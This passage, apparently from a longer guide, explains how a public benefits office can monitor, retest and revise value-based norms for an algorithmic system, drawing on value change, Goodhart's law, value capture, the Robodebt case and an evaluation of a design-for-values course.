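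Updates are easier to notice, but an office may underestimate their effects. If the supplier replaces the language model that writes refusal letters, the office no longer knows how many applicants understand the letters, because it interviewed people who had read the old ones. Results can also change quickly without an obvious cause, as when the bias in Smart Check reversed direction during the pilot.

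### Five kinds of value change

The values may change too. Van de Poel proposed a classification of such changes in *Design for value change* (2018). The examples in the second column come mostly from *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), and the third column applies each kind of change to the benefits office.

| Kind of change | Example | At the benefits office |
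|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value for energy technology in the wake of the energy transition | People start to value human contact once software handles most claims |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Studies found that wind turbine noise can harm the health of people nearby | Doctors report that fraud letters are making claimants ill |
| Priorities change | Car designers once concentrated on drivers and passengers, but now give more weight to protecting other road users | After a scandal, the council ranks avoiding wrongful flags above catching fraud |
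| The meaning changes | People used to think of privacy more in terms of physical space, and now think of it mostly in terms of data | Claimants object to home visits, which the office's privacy tests do not cover |
| The specification changes | The EU outlawed battery cages, so animal welfare now requires different housing for hens | A new law requires refusal letters in the applicant's own language |

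The categories overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues note that one could also describe the change in car design as a new specification of safety. A tester mainly needs to decide how much of the earlier work to repeat. A new specification may require only a new norm and test, while a new meaning requires a new definition first. If a value has emerged or moved up the ranking, the office has to reopen its list of values.

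Van der Weij and colleagues describe several reasons moral values can change. People may learn something new, as with the turbine noise, face a new moral problem, or have an unfamiliar experience. For example, some people found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive even when it was not recording. Each of these gives people a reason to revise their values, but a fall in a survey score alone does not.

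Some designs are hard to adapt when values change. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it to store information forever, although people now want some of it forgotten. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend technology that people can reconfigure or use in several ways. They also recommend "value robustness," which means choosing a design that would still be good enough if priorities or definitions changed. They would find one by picking the option that scores best on average across several possible sets of values.

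The system with the best average total can still score worse than the others under some weights. In the earlier comparison of systems A, B and C, suppose the weight for accuracy could end up anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. A has the best average total, 0.793 against 0.785 for each of the others. But if accuracy's weight fell to 0.5, A's total would be 0.725, while the totals for B and C stay at or above 0.77 across the whole range. An office worried about value change should compare the systems' worst totals as well as their averages.

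### What should trigger a new test, a new norm or withdrawal

The office should decide in advance what will make it act. The table shows one possible arrangement, but the office would have to justify the thresholds itself.

| What to monitor | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|
| Claims: incomes, languages and household types, plus a random sample of unflagged claims | A new form or benefit, or a change of more than a quarter in any group's share of claims |
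| The system: its version, settings and sources of data | Any change, before it goes live |
| Use: the share of flags that caseworkers dismiss and the time they spend on each | A change of more than 10 percentage points in the share, or a halving of the time |
| Outcomes: needless investigations and successful objections in each group | The same figure outside its agreed range for two months running |
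| Time since the last full test | Twelve months, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The two-month rule for outcomes limits false alarms. Suppose the office checks 12 independent figures a month, and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving its range by luck alone. Each month would then have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The chance that at least one of the 12 is out of range by luck in both of two given consecutive months is about 3 percent. The rule also delays the response to a real problem by a month, so the office should investigate a very large change at once.

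The office needs other sources to monitor the values. ValueMonitor, a tool that Van der Weij and colleagues describe, searches texts about a technology for signs of a value, even where the writers do not name it. The office could use such a tool on complaints and council debates. It should also read new laws and court judgments, and ask claimants open questions in yearly interviews.

A new norm is warranted when the law changes, when claimants raise a harm that no test covers, or when staff can meet the norm in a way that defeats its purpose. A failed test is not a sufficient reason. An office whose letters reach 69 percent comprehension will be tempted to lower its minimum from 80 percent to 65, so it should have to give a reason that would still hold if the letters had passed. Whoever approved the old norm, such as the council, should approve the new one.

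The office should suspend the system immediately if a court finds it unlawful or if it is causing serious harm that staff cannot prevent. It should withdraw the system if a fault persists after a fixed repair period, or if the supplier no longer allows the tests that the norms require. The office can realistically suspend the system only if caseworkers can still process claims without it, so it has to keep enough staff trained to do this.

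Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched data to automatically detect debts among welfare recipients, shows how long a harmful system can stay in use. *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that if someone did not respond to a letter, the system forwarded the case to an external debt collector. By 2019 the scheme had identified an estimated 734,000 overpayments, worth 2 billion Australian dollars. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, writes that it ended after a court ruling that followed years of criticism from victims and national inquiries. Anyone who monitored only the overpayments identified would have thought the scheme a success. The number of people who never replied would have been a better warning, since some of them may have moved house or not understood the letter.

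### Five ways to lose sight of a value

An office can follow such a schedule carefully and still lose sight of what its values were for. In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2026) draw on ethnographic studies (observations of people in their own settings) from five European countries. They warn that it is dangerous to invoke public values without specifying what they are and how to realise them, and that the result can even be the opposite of what people intended. Problems arise when values become disconnected from local circumstances, from the people who must realise them, or from other values.

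Moats and colleagues name five such problems: value narrowing, tickboxing, pushing, mismatch and projection. The table gives an interpretation of each name for the benefits office, with invented examples and a suggested sign for reviewers to look for.

| Problem | How it could look at the benefits office | Sign for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Transparency comes to mean only that every refusal letter states a reason | Staff cannot name any part of the value that the tests leave out |
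| Tickboxing | Staff fill in the fairness form after the office has bought the software | Forms for different systems have the same answers, and none has ever changed a decision |
| Pushing | Managers order caseworkers to phone every refused applicant but give them no time to do it | The log shows hundreds of calls that lasted under a minute |
| Mismatch | The office borrows a hospital's privacy norm, which hides facts that caseworkers need | Staff make exceptions to the norm every day |
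| Projection | Designers assume that claimants want speed above all, because they would want it themselves | The record of values cites no claimant as a source |

*Digital ethics by design* (Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, 2025) describes a real case that resembles projection. A Dutch IT professional worked on an application that told citizens which subsidies and services they could get. The team considered privacy, transparency and fairness, but assumed that people failed to claim because they did not know what was available. The professional later reflected that some people might not have claimed because they distrusted the government, in which case the application might not have solved the problem. Interviews with people who had not claimed could have tested the assumption before the team built the application.

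Narrowing is harder to recognise because every test leaves something out. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, has an obligation to remain distinct, and it put this value into practice through an algorithmic system for distributing news. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* follows the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, because researchers knew little about how such systems change news work after their introduction. A reviewer could ask the editors for a distinctive story that the system would rank low. If they could no longer think of one, they might have started to treat the system's rankings as the definition of distinctiveness.

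In *Finding the value of values*, a published response, Scharlach argues that the problem of specification extends beyond public values. This is a useful correction, because an office could easily specify fairness carefully but assume that everyone knows what efficiency means. Software that halves the time a caseworker spends on a claim may double the time the claimant spends uploading documents, so whether it is efficient depends on whose time is counted.

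Scharlach also argues that researchers need methods besides ethnography, because values develop over time and in many places, from everyday practice to policy debates. An observer in one benefits office might see why caseworkers ignore a norm but could not tell how common this was. Combining observation with a search of documents from 300 offices would work better than either method alone, since the documents could show how the offices define the norm but not what caseworkers do with it.

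### Goodhart's law

Measurement can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. This may improve its research at first, but eventually staff publish many variations of the same paper.

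Neth analyses a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the value of a situation depends on several features, but the measure covers only some of them. If people push the measure as high as it will go, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because resources are limited and any still going into those features could have raised the measure instead.

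Neth illustrates this with two features, which at the benefits office might be clear letters, *x*, and a helpful phone line, *y*. Their total value is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and the budget limits 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to 20. Suppose the office starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6. The best it could do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If it measures only the letters and maximises them, it gets about 4.25 for letters and nothing for the phone line, so the total falls to about 4.25.

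An office that works well has more to lose from a narrow target than one that works badly. If this office had only 2 of each, maximising the letters would raise the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore argues that pursuing a measure makes things worse if something unmeasured already contributes so much that losing it would outweigh any gain elsewhere. The theorem describes only the eventual outcome, not how soon the decline begins.

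Setting a minimum for the neglected feature limits the damage. If the office may not let the phone line fall below 2, the most it can reach for letters is 4, and the total is 6, the same as at the start. This is a good argument for setting a minimum for each value. It also suggests that a pass mark is safer than a ranking, because staff who have reached 80 percent comprehension don't need to take more time from the phone line, as they always would if they were competing for first place.

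### Value capture

In Goodhart's law, the measure stops tracking the goal. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, in which the measure changes what people care about. He says this happens when someone with rich and subtle values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simple version comes to dominate their reasoning. He tells of two friends on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

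Nguyen's discussion of American law schools shows the difference. After a magazine began to rank them, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities, because they lost donations and applicants when they dropped in the ranking. Their administrators may have still valued the old missions and only been responding to the incentive. But most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking itself, and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

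The two problems can occur separately. A caseworker who pads her statistics, knowing that this helps nobody, makes the measure less accurate without changing her values. Another may sincerely believe that any applicant who can answer the office's three questions understands the refusal, and never consider anything else. Her results could still be accurate, but she would not notice if they stopped being so. Nguyen calls this "application capture," because the person still describes the value in the same words but applies it according to the metric.

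Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics. Someone can count steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels healthier, and change or drop the target if she does not. An office can do the same if it regularly compares its measure with the full value and is prepared to replace the measure. Large organisations find this difficult because they need figures that mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The hide, an old English measure, was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. It was a good measure of what land was worth to a family, but only local people could apply it. A distant government could manage acres much more easily. Like the acre, a national score for refusal letters means the same thing everywhere and is easier to manage from a distance, but it may miss what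 a local debt counsellor knows about the people who receive the letters.

### Unmeasured values and possible remedies

An office should still measure its most important values, because organisations easily neglect whatever they do not count. One of Nguyen's examples shows this. When humanities departments at his university agreed on goals to present to its administration, they chose 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work, but creativity was not on the list because nobody had a way to track it over the years. He accepts that some shared metrics are worth using despite their drawbacks, for example in cutting carbon dioxide emissions, where many people have to coordinate precisely.

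The office therefore needs measures that are harder to game and easier to correct. Using several helps, because staff who drop useful advice from letters to raise comprehension scores might then do worse on a count of missed benefits. Neth points out that a set of measures can still leave out something that matters if nobody can measure it. Replacing a measure when it stops working has the same limit. He also considers stopping when things get worse, which requires only a general sense of whether they are improving or declining. But an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

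Hidden test cases prevent a supplier from tuning its software to the test, but they don't correct a badly chosen measure. Secrecy can also hide the norm itself, which was the objection to the US government's undisclosed benchmarks for neutrality. The office could avoid this by publishing the norm, the pass mark and the old cases, and keeping only the next set of cases secret.

Open comment is the best way to discover what the measures miss. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) argues that current AI governance gives communities no meaningful way to challenge or shape the values behind a system, and proposes a framework in which they define those values themselves. *When values are in dispute* presents three case studies, on wearable sensors, automated vehicles and AI, of "ethics dialogues" in which non-experts help assess values. But the people who comment are seldom typical, and their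 complaints do not show how common a problem is. The office still has to turn a convincing comment into a norm and test it.

### Does the method work in practice?

All this takes skill and time, and few researchers have examined whether public servants can do it. Sattlegger and colleagues evaluated a course in design for values, the approach behind the values hierarchy, at a Dutch government IT organisation. They ran the course twice between 2022 and 2024, each time in six four-hour sessions over three months. The 12 participants, who included project managers, advisers and architects, practised on two imaginary AI systems, one for charging electric cars and one for telling citizens which benefits they could get.

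Several months after one course and a year after the other, the researchers held a workshop and read out 13 statements. Participants raised a green card to agree, a red card to disagree, or both. The evaluation records nine responses to each statement, including these:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed | Both | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know more about the ethical aspects of data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
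| I can raise ethical aspects with colleagues | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| The course gave me practical tools for my daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Because of the course, I consult my team or client about values more often | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| I need more practical experience to apply the methods | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Most participants felt they knew more, but only two fully agreed that they had gained practical tools. Participants most valued the shared language the course gave them. One said it helped to name "the elephant in the room." Some later added the methods to contracting documents or set up a working group on AI.

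However, participants said they used the approach to reflect on values early in a project, not to translate them into technical requirements. Testing depends on that translation. Two participants found it hard to tell when they had specified a value well enough, and asked, "What is a good norm?" One of the two also wanted the organisation to say which values it was testing against. Participants reported that an existing legal framework tended to crowd out discussion of values, and that projects often settled for "good enough" when time and money ran out.

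The study is weak evidence both for and against the course having an effect. Participation was voluntary, although supervisors encouraged some people to join, so most participants already cared about ethics. This may explain why five of the nine denied that the course had made them ask new critical questions. The researchers designed, taught and evaluated the course, and participants may have been reluctant to criticise their teachers in person. There was no control group. Participants had noticed more discussion of ethics in their teams, but could not tell whether the course or a wider change in government had caused it. Sattlegger and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and their own involvement, yet conclude that the teaching helped to cultivate ethical virtues, which nine people's self-reports cannot establish.

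The study also did not examine whether any system treated citizens better as a result. Slingerland and colleagues plan to compare developers who use their toolbox with developers who do not, which would come closer to testing this. A better study would have both groups design the same benefits system, then count how many applicants were wrongly refused and how many of them could get the decision corrected.
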